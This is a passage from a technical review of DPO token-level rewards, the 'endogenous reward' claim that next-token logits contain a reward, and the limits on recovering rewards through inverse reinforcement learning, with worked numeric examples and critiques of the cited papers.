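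*TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) separated likelihood from reward more clearly. When the reward comes only at the end, the scores of the first *K* tokens add up to *V*\*(*s_K*) − *V*\*(*s*₀), so their sum should indicate how promising an unfinished response is. The method starts 128 responses, keeps the quarter with the highest sums, continues each of these in four different ways, and repeats. It then uses an explicit reward model to select the final response. The baseline, best-of-128 sampling, finishes all 128 responses before using the reward model to select one.

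On 100 prompts with a limit of 384 tokens, GPT-4 preferred the tree search to the baseline 61.5% of the time. When Qiu and colleagues guided the search by the DPO model's log-probability alone, without dividing by the reference model, GPT-4 preferred it only 21.7% of the time. This is consistent with the equation above, because a likelihood search maximizes reward plus the reference model's log-probability. It therefore also favors common wording, which can outweigh the reward over hundreds of tokens. The log-ratio removes the reference model's contribution. However, the DPO model had learned from preferences labeled by the same reward model that picked the winners, so some agreement between them was built in.

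### Steering a large model with two small ones

If the log-ratio of a tuned model to its base model is a reward, one can apply it to a different base model. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, do this by multiplying the next-token probabilities of a large untuned model by the ratio of two small ones:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{large}}(a \mid s)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{small,\,tuned}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{small,\,base}}(a \mid s)}\right)^{\lambda} = \pi_{\mathrm{large}}(a \mid s)\, e^{\lambda A(s,a)/\beta}$$

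*A* is the small model's log-ratio score, and λ is 1 in the basic method. A larger λ has the same effect as a smaller β. Rafailov and colleagues include this technique in their theory as a case of steering by an advantage. They reuse β as the exponent and print $e^{\beta A}$, but raising the ratio to the power β gives $e^{A}$.

In one example, a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model puts its probability on the wrong cities. The large base model gives high probability to the correct city, but also to his year of birth, which doesn't answer the question. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by the ratio of the small tuned model's probabilities to the small base model's suppresses the year and keeps the correct city.

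Mitchell and colleagues tested three model families, with small models of 7 billion parameters and large ones of 65 to 180 billion, and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. The combination closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between a small tuned model and a large tuned one. It needs no further training, and running it takes close to the same computation as running the large model alone. By mixing two ratios with different weights, the researchers could also trade helpfulness against harmlessness while the model was in use. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) performs the same operation by adding the difference between the small models' logits to the large model's.

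The method is only approximately optimal because the small model's advantage for a token depends on how the small model would continue, and the large model may continue differently. An exact solution would require new values for every state under the large model. Mitchell and colleagues say they normalize one token at a time because normalizing over whole responses is intractable.

Successful steering is also weak evidence that the small model was trained on a reward. The chat models used in two of the three families had only supervised training on recorded conversations. Any change in behavior between two models can be written as a log-ratio and transferred, which is another consequence of how general the soft Q-value identity is.

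### Why preferred responses can become less likely

One might expect DPO to make preferred responses more probable. In practice their probability often falls during training, while that of rejected responses falls faster. Rafailov and colleagues argue that this should happen, using an identity for the average score of responses drawn from the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

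The average is zero when training starts from the reference model. It must fall once the two models differ, because the divergence is then positive.

This part of the argument is correct, but it holds for any change to the model, even one unrelated to preferences. Mei and colleagues show that, at the optimum, the average score equals minus the optimal value if one shifts the rewards so that the reference model's average reward is zero. In the example, the reference model earns 1 point on average. The optimal value is 0.240 above that level, so the average score is −0.240. A lower average score can therefore accompany a better policy.

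Preferred responses can still gain probability under the identity. In the example, AA rises from 25% to 53% while the average score falls. BA drops from 25% to 20%, although people would usually prefer it to AB. Both changes are correct, so whether a preferred response should become more or less likely depends on how it compares with everything else the model could write, not just with the response it was paired with.

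Rafailov and colleagues try to close this gap by pointing out that developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses first. They conclude that the preferred responses are then samples from the reference model and must fall. This requires the reference model to match the distribution of preferred responses exactly. If that distribution is $p_w$, the average score of preferred responses is

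$$\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_w \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_w \,\|\, \pi)$$

The first term is zero only for a perfect match. Otherwise, the average rises if DPO brings the model closer to the preferred responses and falls if it moves the model further from them. Their experiment used one pass of fine-tuning, after which a perfect match is unlikely, so the argument makes a fall plausible but doesn't prove it.

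The measurements agree with the prediction. When the model was fine-tuned before DPO, the scores of both preferred and rejected responses fell. Without that fine-tuning, the average score showed little trend and the scores of preferred responses stayed above zero. But higher scores didn't mean better text. In two of the three printed samples, the model without prior fine-tuning answered an English post in Chinese script.

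Other work points to causes that the averaging argument leaves out. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls the effect likelihood displacement and produces it with a single prompt and one-token answers. When the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings, the tokens that gained the most probability often meant the opposite of the preferred one. *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds that preferred responses also become less likely on test data, and likewise links this to similarity between the two responses in a pair. Lowering the probability of one response can also lower the probability of a similar one.

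The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' scores, so −2 for the preferred response and −5 for the rejected one fit the data exactly as well as +5 and +2. When both responses become less likely, the probability they lose goes to text that nobody compared, which the loss does not directly constrain. A negative score for a preferred response is therefore not a sign that the model learned to avoid it. How well the scores rank unfamiliar responses has to be tested separately.

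### A different advantage from the same preferences

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, change the loss itself. They optimize one token at a time and assume that the reference model will write the rest. Their Q-value is thus the ordinary expected reward under the reference model, instead of the soft Q-value under the optimal policy. Solving for the advantage gives each token the score

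$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)} + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

The added term exactly offsets the negative average in the previous identity, so the reference model's average score is now zero at every step.

The two methods can divide credit differently among tokens. In the example, the reference model's average reward is 1 point after either first token. The new score for a first A is therefore 0, and the second A gets +1. DPO gives them +0.194 and +0.566, because its scores account for a better policy taking advantage of the higher reward available after A. Both sets of scores predict the same choices between whole responses, since the advantages of any policy add up to the total reward minus a constant for the prompt. The form of the loss therefore determines which scores are learned, because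 preferences alone can't distinguish them.

The one-step method also has a different optimum, which improves on the reference model but doesn't maximize the original objective. It leaves the first token at 50% A and produces AA 44% of the time, compared with 53% for the optimal policy.

Zeng and colleagues tested two versions on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, again with Pythia 2.8B. The version that follows directly from the derivation had an alignment accuracy of 60.1% and a response entropy of 4.73, compared with 59.4% and 3.20 for DPO. A modified version, which gives less weight to the divergence term and stops that term from increasing the divergence on preferred responses, reached 67.3% accuracy and an entropy of 4.92. The theory thus explains the greater diversity better than it explains the gain in accuracy, most of which appeared only after the modifications.

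### The gap between training reward and generated text

In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that a sum over all tokens gives too little weight to the first ones. A model is most uncertain at the beginning of a response, and an early mistake affects everything after it, but in a long response the early scores are a small part of the total.

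To measure this, they took 1,000 pairs of responses, cut both responses in each pair at various points, had a model complete them, and scored the results with an explicit reward model. The difference in quality between preferred and rejected responses appeared early and then grew ever more slowly. Their remedy is to cut both responses in each training pair to the length of the shorter one.

They prove that comparing partial responses of equal length leads to the same optimal policy as comparing whole ones, if the comparison includes the value of the state where each response is cut. That value is unknown, so in practice they keep the original preference label and assume it still applies. In three tests, the ranking stayed the same after the cut in 91% to 99% of pairs.

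The change raised the length-corrected win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with DPO from 12.9% to 24.7% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following. On a safety test, the share of safe responses rose from 45% to 82%. Results for stronger models were mixed. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model improved from 65.9% to 70.4% on the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 measure but fell from 36.3% to 29.1% on Arena-Hard, another benchmark. The method reduced performance in a setting where labels were less often still correct after the cut, and Xiao and colleagues don't expect it to suit mathematics, where a response's quality may depend entirely on its final answer.

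Their comparisons suggest that early tokens explain only part of the gain. Another method, SamPO, removes length differences by scoring a random subset of tokens, and reached 22.4% on the same Mistral test. A third, D²PO, gives early tokens more weight and reached only 15.1%. With DPO, most of the gain therefore seems to come from making the two responses equally long.

The size of these gains matters more than their cause when reading token-level rewards from a DPO model. In theory, training on whole responses and training on properly valued partial responses lead to the same policy, and so to the same token scores. But truncating the responses produced very different models from the same preference data, so an actual DPO model's scores may be far from the advantages the theorem describes.

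## Does a model trained only to predict text contain a reward?

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) claim in *Generalist Reward Models* that a model trained only to predict text already contains a usable reward, whereas DPO learns its reward from human comparisons. They argue that a model that has learned to predict the next token has solved an inverse reinforcement learning problem in which the experts are the people who wrote its training text. On this view, the model's logits are soft Q-values, and a short calculation turns them into a reward without preference data, a reference model or further training. They call this the endogenous reward and suggest that it could make the reward-modeling stage of RLHF obsolete.

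### Deriving the endogenous reward

The derivation begins with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that puts the experts as far as possible ahead of the best competing policy:

$$\max_r \min_\pi \left( \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + \beta\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\Big] \right)$$

Here $\pi_E$ is the writers' policy and $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy. For a fixed reward, the best competitor is the soft-optimal policy, which achieves the soft value of the prompt, *V*(*s*₀). Inverse soft Q-learning, the 2021 method of Garg and colleagues, then replaces each reward with *Q*(*s,a*) − *V*(*s′*), the inverted soft Bellman equation without a reference model. For one response by an expert, the objective becomes

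$$\sum_t \big[Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1})\big] - V(s_0) = \sum_t \big[Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)\big] = \beta \sum_t \log \pi_Q(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\pi_Q$ is the softmax of the Q-values at temperature β. The first step regroups the values, as in the token-level derivation of DPO. The right-hand side is β times the log-probability of the text, which is the quantity that next-token training maximizes. The logits of a model that has reached this maximum therefore solve the inverse problem too.

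The endogenous reward of a token is its Q-value minus the value of the next state, with both computed from the model's own logits:

$$\hat r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s') = \beta \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - V(s')$$

Over a whole response *y* to a prompt *x*, the intermediate values cancel:

$$\sum_t \hat r(s_t,a_t) = \beta \log \pi(y \mid x) + V(x)$$

*V*(*x*) is the same for every response to a prompt, so ranking responses by their endogenous reward means ranking them by their probability. Li and colleagues make the same point when they say that a response that occurs often in the training data gets a higher reward.

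In the two-token example, the optimal model produces AA 53.4% of the time, AB 7.2%, and BA and BB 19.7% each. Adding the starting value of 2.627 to the logarithm of each probability gives 2, 0, 1 and 1, the rewards the designers chose. The method recovers the rewards exactly here because the text comes from a policy that is soft-optimal for a single reward.

Li and colleagues also count generative verifiers as a special case. A generative verifier is a model prompted to judge whether an answer to a question is correct, with the probability of "Yes" used as the reward. The formula is the same if one treats "Yes" as the whole response. But the verifier's reward measures how likely the model is to call an answer correct, whereas the endogenous reward measures how likely the model is to write that answer. For example, a model may be likely to write a popular misconception but unlikely to call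 it correct.

### How well does it judge responses?

Li and colleagues computed the endogenous reward from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, and tested it on RM-Bench, where a reward model must pick the better of two responses. The benchmark emphasizes sensitivity to subtle differences in content and resistance to stylistic bias. The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 50.

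| Method | Chat | Math | Code | Safety | Hard pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (explicit) | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward (explicit) | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| Generative verifier (same Qwen model) | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 | 64.6 |

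The endogenous reward matches explicit reward models on average without any training, but almost entirely because of its chat score. In math and code, it is only a few points better than guessing and trails both explicit models. Its lead of 0.1 points in the average means little. The average over the four subjects agrees with the average over RM-Bench's three difficulty levels for the explicit models, but the two are 71.5 and 70.2 for the endogenous reward, so the rows may not be strictly comparable.

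The reward also changes with instructions. Li and colleagues used a dataset in which the preferred answer depends on the reader's field, and gave the model a system prompt for each field. With the matching prompt, accuracy was 76.9% for academia, 69.2% for business, 63.0% for literature and art, and 72.1% for entertainment. With the entertainment prompt, accuracy on the academic pairs fell to 30.4%. A conditional probability should behave this way, since a prompt about entertainment makes entertaining answers more likely.

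The endogenous reward did less well on a later, harder test of this ability. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) collected four answers to each task in different styles and wrote a prompt to suit each one. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to teenagers at a community workshop. The endogenous reward picked the right answer from a pair 61.3% of the time, compared with 66.8% for a generative verifier using the same Qwen model and 64.7% for the Skywork model. It had beaten both on RM-Bench. On *RMGAP* it outperformed only two DPO models among these comparisons, which scored about 55%. The second author, Yi-Chen Li, had also been a lead author of *Generalist Reward Models*, so the lower score is unlikely to be due to an implementation biased against the method.

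The original experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which weakens their link to the theory because the model wasn't trained only to predict text. Its developers had also applied preference optimization and reinforcement learning, so its probabilities may reflect what people preferred as well as what people wrote.

The other detail is that the tested score isn't the log-probability of the response. Li and colleagues reasoned that early tokens influence later ones, so they gave later tokens less weight. On most tests, each token counted 5% less than the one before, which puts about 95% of the total weight on the first 60 tokens. (On RM-Bench the reduction was 7% per token, down to a minimum weight of 3%.) With a discount factor γ, the values no longer cancel:

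$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, \hat r(s_t,a_t) = \beta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) + V(s_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \gamma^{t-1} V(s_t)$$

The last term depends on the overall level of the logits at each step, which next-token training doesn't determine. The benchmark results are therefore for a variant of the endogenous reward that the theorems don't cover.

One of those theorems concerns the accuracy of comparisons. It assumes that the writers' policy is soft-optimal for some true reward *r*\*. Let *H* be the length of a response and ε the largest error in the model's log-probabilities, over every possible token in every possible context. Then the predicted probability that one response beats another differs from the true one by at most

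$$\frac{\beta H \varepsilon}{2}$$

For 300 tokens, β = 1 and an error ε of 0.01, the bound is 1.5, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Real values of ε are likely to be much larger. If writers use some token once in a trillion times and the model gives it a probability of one in a million, the error is already 13.8, although both probabilities are too small to matter in practice.

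The assumption about the writers is weak, since any distribution over texts is soft-optimal for some reward. That reward is the log-frequency of the text plus a constant. The theorem shows that a good model of the writers recovers this reward, but it does not establish whether the reward is related to helpfulness or truth.

### One training loss, several inverse problems

Li and colleagues solve an inverse problem that is maximum likelihood written in terms of Q-values. Their equivalence is correct, but it can show only that a model fits its training text. Calling the result a reward is the substantive step, and it depends on which inverse problem one starts from.

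In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) study supervised fine-tuning and penalize distance from the pretrained model instead of rewarding entropy. The pretrained model's probabilities stay constant during training, so they drop out of the gradient, leaving the ordinary next-token loss again. The same model, trained the same way, therefore supports both readings. In this one, the implied reward is the log-ratio score plus value terms, so a word no longer scores well merely for being common. A word that fine-tuning raised from 1% to 10%, for example, has a low log-probability but a high log-ratio.

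Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier kept a part of inverse soft Q-learning that Li and colleagues leave out, a penalty on the size of the reward. They showed that the method then minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\lambda\,\big(V(s) + \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma V(s')\big)^2 - \log \pi(a \mid s)\Big]$$

The first term is λ times the square of the implied reward, up to a change of units. It is called a temporal-difference term because it ties each state's value to the next state's value. The second term is the likelihood objective used in ordinary next-token training. Setting λ to zero leaves only this second term, which does not constrain the values in this way.

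They also tested whether the implied rewards tracked response quality. They sampled responses on three tasks and compared each response's total implied reward with a standard quality measure, which was word overlap with a reference text for summaries and translations, and answer correctness for grade-school math. For models with plain next-token training, the rank correlations were between −0.05 and 0.04. For models trained with the extra term and some of their own samples, the correlations were 0.17 for math, 0.43 for translation and 0.41 to 0.65 for summaries.

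The near-zero figures are the most direct evidence against the claim that next-token training alone produces an informative reward, at least for these fine-tuned models. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the second method had the model's own samples as examples of text that should score lower than the human text. The correlations also appear to pool responses to different prompts. Rewards for different prompts contain different constants, so pooling them could hide a relationship that exists within each prompt.

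### Can a model improve by training on its own likelihood?

Li and colleagues' second theorem compares imitation with reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward. Errors compound in imitation because one unusual token leads to a context that the training data didn't cover, where further mistakes become more likely. The theorem bounds how far the imitating model falls short of the writers under *r*\* by a multiple of *H*²ε. For a model that maximizes the endogenous reward, the bound is a multiple of *H*ε. Li and colleagues call this the first theoretical proof that reinforcement learning is effective for language models.

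These are upper bounds, so a higher bound doesn't imply a larger actual loss. With 100 tokens, ε = 0.001 and β = 1, the constants in the proof give a bound of about 7 points for the imitating model and 0.2 for the retrained one. Actual losses of 0.1 and 0.2, respectively, would satisfy both bounds, and retraining would have made the model worse. The second bound also includes the error on text that the retrained model writes. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out that reinforcement learning moves a policy further and further from the text on which its reward was learned. The worst-case ε covers these contexts in principle, but it would have to be very large to do so.

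Such training could help for a simpler reason. The theorem's retrained model maximizes its reward with no entropy bonus or KL penalty, so it always produces the most probable response. In the two-token example, writers who follow the soft-optimal policy average 1.46 points because they sometimes choose inferior responses, while a model that always writes AA scores 2. If the variety in human text is noise around a shared goal, removing it improves the responses.

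For real text, however, the most probable response is often a poor one. Every log-probability is zero or negative, so adding a token never raises the total. A one-word reply with a probability of 1% has a log-probability of −4.6, which is much higher than the −21 of a 200-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 90%. *Beyond Imitation* includes a short proof that the objective favors stopping immediately wherever the end-of-text token is the most probable choice. Li and colleagues pad all responses to the same length in their analysis, but this doesn't help if the padding tokens have a probability of 100%, because they then add nothing to the total.

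Their experiment avoided the extreme case by using a KL penalty and the discounted score. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model pretrained for mathematics, on math problems. A frozen copy of the same model supplied the reward. The average score over five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. The gains ranged from 1.4 points on the AIME 2024 competition (19.0 to 20.4) to 10.7 on Minerva (12.1 to 22.8).

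The improvement is real and comes from a model's own probabilities, but its cause is uncertain. The discount gives the 300th token of a solution a weight of about two in ten million, so the reward contained almost no direct information about whether the final answer was right. In the example Li and colleagues print, the original model drifts into nonsense and Python code, while the retrained one gives a short, clear solution, so some of the gain may come from tidier output. A comparison with an unrelated reward would help separate these explanations, but they don't report one.

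They say that repeating the step would not change the model further. The retrained model is already optimal for the endogenous reward, so extracting a reward from it and training on that reward would produce the same model. The procedure concentrates probability on text that the original model already favored and adds no new information about which text is good.

### Subtracting an earlier checkpoint

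*Beyond Imitation*, which appeared four months later, proves the same equivalence for supervised fine-tuning but uses a different reward. The method fine-tunes a pretrained model on 100,000 demonstrations and saves a copy halfway through. The reward for a token is the difference between the final model's log-probability and the halfway copy's:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \log \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{half}}(a \mid s)$$

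This difference can be positive or negative, which removes the built-in advantage of short responses. The method then continues training with REINFORCE, which raises or lowers the probability of each sampled token according to the rewards that follow it. The method is called Dense-Path REINFORCE because every token has its own reward.

The experiments covered four pretrained models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o compared the retrained models' answers with those of the fine-tuned originals. On three sets of prompts, the retrained models won between 55% and 67% of comparisons. Giving the total reward only at the end of each response usually worked less well. For Mistral-7B, this reduced the win rate on AlpacaEval from 61.0% to 46.6%.

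When the experiment used the final model's log-probability alone, without the halfway copy, win rates fell to between 40% and 51%, meaning the retrained model's answers were about as good as the original model's or worse. This log-probability is the endogenous reward without its value terms, which don't change the expected training gradient.

One result doesn't fit neatly. A variant that kept the value terms won between 52% and 64% of comparisons. The formula printed for it doesn't include the halfway copy, but the description doesn't make clear whether the variant subtracted it. If the formula is complete, this variant is the endogenous reward itself, and it worked, but it should have performed like the log-probability alone, apart from noise and implementation details.

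The paper's theory gives limited support to its choice of reward. One theorem bounds the error in the reward by the error in the policy, but it requires a strongly convex penalty on rewards, one that rises at least as steeply as a quadratic. The equivalence with fine-tuning holds only without such a penalty. In experiments, the best saved copy came from about halfway through training, and the best discount factor was 1. Factors between 0.93 and 0.99, a range that includes the values Li and colleagues used, gave lower win rates.

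The successful reward is a log-ratio score with a half-trained reference model. It measures which tokens became more likely during the second half of fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning then pushes the model further in that direction. This can improve a model whether or not the people who wrote the demonstrations were maximizing anything. The score requires two models, so it doesn't support the claim that the logits of a single model are enough.

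### Adding a test of correctness

*LC-ERD* builds on the endogenous reward but objects that it measures likelihood instead of sound reasoning, a fault the paper calls "mimetic bias". Its remedy is to sample 64 solutions to each problem, keep those that pass a check on the outcome, and combine their token probabilities into a consensus. A shaping term then rewards steps that bring the model closer to this consensus. If *D*(*s*) is the KL divergence between the model in training and the consensus, and *c* is a weight, the reward for a token is

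$$\beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(a \mid s) + c\,\big[D(s) - \gamma D(s')\big]$$

The shaping term also contains the soft values, but with the opposite sign, so they cancel. Only the log-probability part of the endogenous reward remains, and the information about correctness comes from the check.

With Qwen2.5-72B, the success rate on the MATH benchmark was 46.2% for the base model, 53.9% with the endogenous reward and 65.2% with *LC-ERD*. Without its shaping term, *LC-ERD* reached 58.4%. The paper also reports that "logic consistency" rose from 62.4 with the endogenous reward to 91.2, but this score measures agreement with the kind of consensus that *LC-ERD* trains toward, so the success rates are better evidence. They suggest that likelihood becomes more useful once something else identifies the correct solutions.

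### Whose reward would it be?

Inverse reinforcement learning was designed to learn from an expert with a goal, such as a driver trying to reach a destination. Pretraining text comes from many people with different goals, including advertisers and their critics, students and teachers, and people who were joking. Wulfmeier and colleagues, who worked with curated demonstrations, note that pretraining data are "less optimal" and less representative of preferred behavior.

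Suppose half the people who review a restaurant are fans and half are critics (the numbers are invented). Fans assign 4 points to a glowing review, 3 to a balanced one and 0 to a scathing one. Critics assign 0, 3 and 4. If both groups write soft-optimally with β = 1, each produces its favorite review 72% of the time, a balanced one 27% and the opposite extreme 1%. In the combined text, glowing and scathing reviews each make up 37% and balanced ones 27%. The balanced review therefore gets the lowest endogenous reward, 0.33 points below the other two, even though the two groups' average reward is 3 points for the balanced review and 2 for either extreme.

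More data or better training wouldn't change this ranking, because even a perfect model of this text would give the same one. The logarithm of a mixture of policies differs from the average of the rewards behind them, and it also depends on how much each group writes. If fans posted ten times as often as critics, glowing reviews would get a higher reward even if nobody's opinion had changed.

A prompt can separate the groups. If the text so far shows that the reviewer is a critic, the model's probabilities should approach those of critics, and so should the reward. This may be why the field-specific prompts worked as well as they did. The reward therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and someone has to decide which writers the prompt should describe. Li and colleagues warn that training on the endogenous reward could amplify biases in the text, because false or harmful statements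 that fit the model's learned patterns would receive high reward. They suggest correcting this with occasional feedback from people or fixed rules.

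## How much of the original reward can be recovered from a trained model?

Reinforcement learning normally starts from a single reward, though pretraining text may not have one behind it. Even if reinforcement learning reached the exact optimum for its reward, the model's probabilities would be consistent with many other rewards. Some of these differ from the original harmlessly, but others rank the same responses differently.

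### Moving reward between tokens

In the two-token example, the designers give 2 points for AA, 0 for AB, and 1 for BA and BB, all at the last token. Suppose they instead give 1.5 points for a first A, then 0.5 for a second A or −1.5 for a B. Each response's total reward stays the same. The soft value after a first A falls from 1.434 to −0.066, which offsets the 1.5 points already given, so the optimal model's probabilities don't change.

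The logits have the same ambiguity. Under the original reward, the Q-values after a first A are 1.307 and −0.693. Subtracting 1.5 from both leaves the softmax unchanged, but the inverted Bellman equation now gives a reward of 1.5 for the first A, and 0.5 or −1.5 for the second token. Shifting all the logits in one state moves reward between the token that leads to the state and the tokens that follow it. Rafailov and colleagues therefore identify the level of the logits, which the softmax doesn't determine, with the potential Φ in potential-based shaping.

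For text, shaping covers every possible redistribution. Take two rewards, *r* and *r′*, that give each complete response to a prompt the same total, and let Φ(*s*) be the sum of *r′* − *r* over the tokens from the prompt to *s*. Only one path leads to each text, so Φ is well defined, and it is zero at the end of every response because the totals agree. Adding one token changes it by

$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = r'(s,a) - r(s,a)$$

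which is the definition of shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that any change other than shaping or multiplying the reward by a positive number can make a worse policy optimal, unless one assumes more about the decision process.

These shifts cancel in an undiscounted sum of the endogenous reward over a response, but not with the 5% discount per token that Li and colleagues usually applied. For example, adding 10 to all the next-token logits after a given first token would lower the score of every response that begins with that token by 0.5 (at β = 1). This could reverse the ranking of two responses without changing any probability.

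### The constant, the scale and the reference model

We also can't recover the constant for each prompt. A reward model might give typical answers to an easy question 8 points and typical answers to a hard one 2 points, but the trained model's probabilities would not reflect this difference.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that for any policy that gives every action some probability, and any function *v* of the state, exactly one reward makes the policy optimal with *v* as its soft value. They also note that with *n* states and *k* actions, there are *nk* rewards to find but only *n*(*k* − 1) independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1, which leaves one number per state free.

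The two-token example has three states, six rewards and three free numbers: one constant for the prompt, and one split of the reward after each first token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, only one number in 50,000 is missing in each state, but that number is needed to separate a token's immediate reward from the value of what follows.

That count assumes β is known, but doubling β and every reward together leaves the policy unchanged. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, note that assuming the wrong entropy weight never changes how the inferred reward orders policies. The wrong weight does matter when someone trains a new model on the recovered reward. If the true β was 1 and the observer assumed 2, the recovered rewards would be twice as large as they should be. A new model trained on them with β = 1 would write AA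 78% of the time instead of 53%.

Assuming the wrong reference model can distort the recovered rewards more. Suppose an observer believes that the reference model began with A 80% of the time, when the true figure was 50%. The observer then attributes less of AA's probability to training, because the assumed reference model would have written AA 40% of the time. Up to a constant, the observer recovers 1.53 for AA, −0.47 for AB, and 1.92 for BA and BB, and concludes that responses beginning with B are the best. Given the assumed reference model, the trained model is exactly optimal for these rewards too.

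This is a practical problem for anyone examining a released model. The model may have gone through several stages of training, each with its own starting point, and the developers may not have published the earlier versions.

### What would narrow the possibilities?

Comparing policies optimized for the same reward under different conditions would help recover it. Cao and colleagues consider two agents that share a reward but discount the future differently or act in different environments. If the two situations differ enough, the agents' policies together determine the reward up to a constant. In the example, giving all the reward at the end and giving 1.5 points for a first A lead to the same model without discounting. If the second token's reward and penalty counted half as much, the optimal model would begin with A 55% of the time under the first scheme and 72% under the second.

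Text doesn't meet the conditions for the full result, however. Even with both discount factors, two of the example's three free numbers remain undetermined. The first is a constant added to every reward in the starting state. Cao and colleagues explain that this doesn't affect an agent's decisions if the agent can never return to that state, and generation never returns to the prompt because it only adds tokens. The second is a constant added to the second token's reward in all four responses.

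Different kinds of human feedback also determine different parts of the reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what each kind would reveal with unlimited data. Knowing the exact total reward of every response leaves only the split among tokens undetermined. Comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model also leave an additive constant undetermined. DPO compares only responses to the same prompt, so this constant can differ between prompts. If people also compared responses to different prompts, there would be a single constant for all prompts.

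We can infer the size of a difference in reward only if the comparisons are noisy. If 73% of people prefer one response to another, the Bradley–Terry model puts the gap in reward at 1 point. If everyone always chose the better response, we could learn the order from the data but not whether the gap was 10 points or 1,000.

An observer can also use an assumption to choose among the remaining rewards. In standard RLHF, the reward model's score arrives only at the end of a response, so one can assign each response's summed log-ratio score to its last token. This leaves only the constant for each prompt undetermined. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, study a more general assumption, which fixes the average reward in every state under some chosen policy. Suppose the rewards of the two tokens in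 each state of the example must average zero. The first tokens then earn 0, the tokens after a first A earn +1 and −1, and the tokens after a first B earn 0. This solution is unique, but it differs from the designers' rewards, which don't satisfy the assumption. The guarantees for limited data in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise apply to one reward function chosen from those that fit.

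Some uses, such as comparing policies, don't require choosing one reward from the many that fit the model. Van der Laan and colleagues show that the log-probability of each action is a valid reward when the agent receives an entropy bonus. Its soft value is zero in every state, because the probabilities sum to 1, and it differs from the true reward only by shaping. It therefore gives the exact difference in expected return between any two policies. With a KL penalty, the log-ratio score also gives this difference. In the example, always writing AA earns 2 points and the reference model earns 1 on average. Their average summed scores are 0.760 and −0.240, which also differ by 1.

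We can use the same reasoning to predict how an agent would adapt if it lost some of its options. Suppose a filter bans AA, and the designers retrain the model with the same rewards, β and reference model. The new model begins with A just 16% of the time, because A can now lead only to AB. Every reward consistent with the original model gives this figure.

Such predictions stop working when the discount factor or the transitions change, as van der Laan and colleagues emphasize. Skalse and colleagues prove a strong version of this for environments where one action, such as a search engine query, can have several outcomes. If the reward can depend on the outcome, shifting reward between outcomes without changing the average doesn't affect behavior. But if the outcome probabilities then change, the inferred reward for the affected actions can take any value.

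### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

DPO's scores are advantages, and Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, argue that the output of many explicit reward models is better understood as an advantage too. They think people compare two pieces of behavior by what else was possible and where each one leads, not only by total reward, as is usually assumed. In one of their examples, two short paths both lose 2 points, but one is the best available and the other leaves the traveler 4 points worse off than necessary. They expect people to prefer the first path. A model fitted to such preferences learns the optimal advantage.

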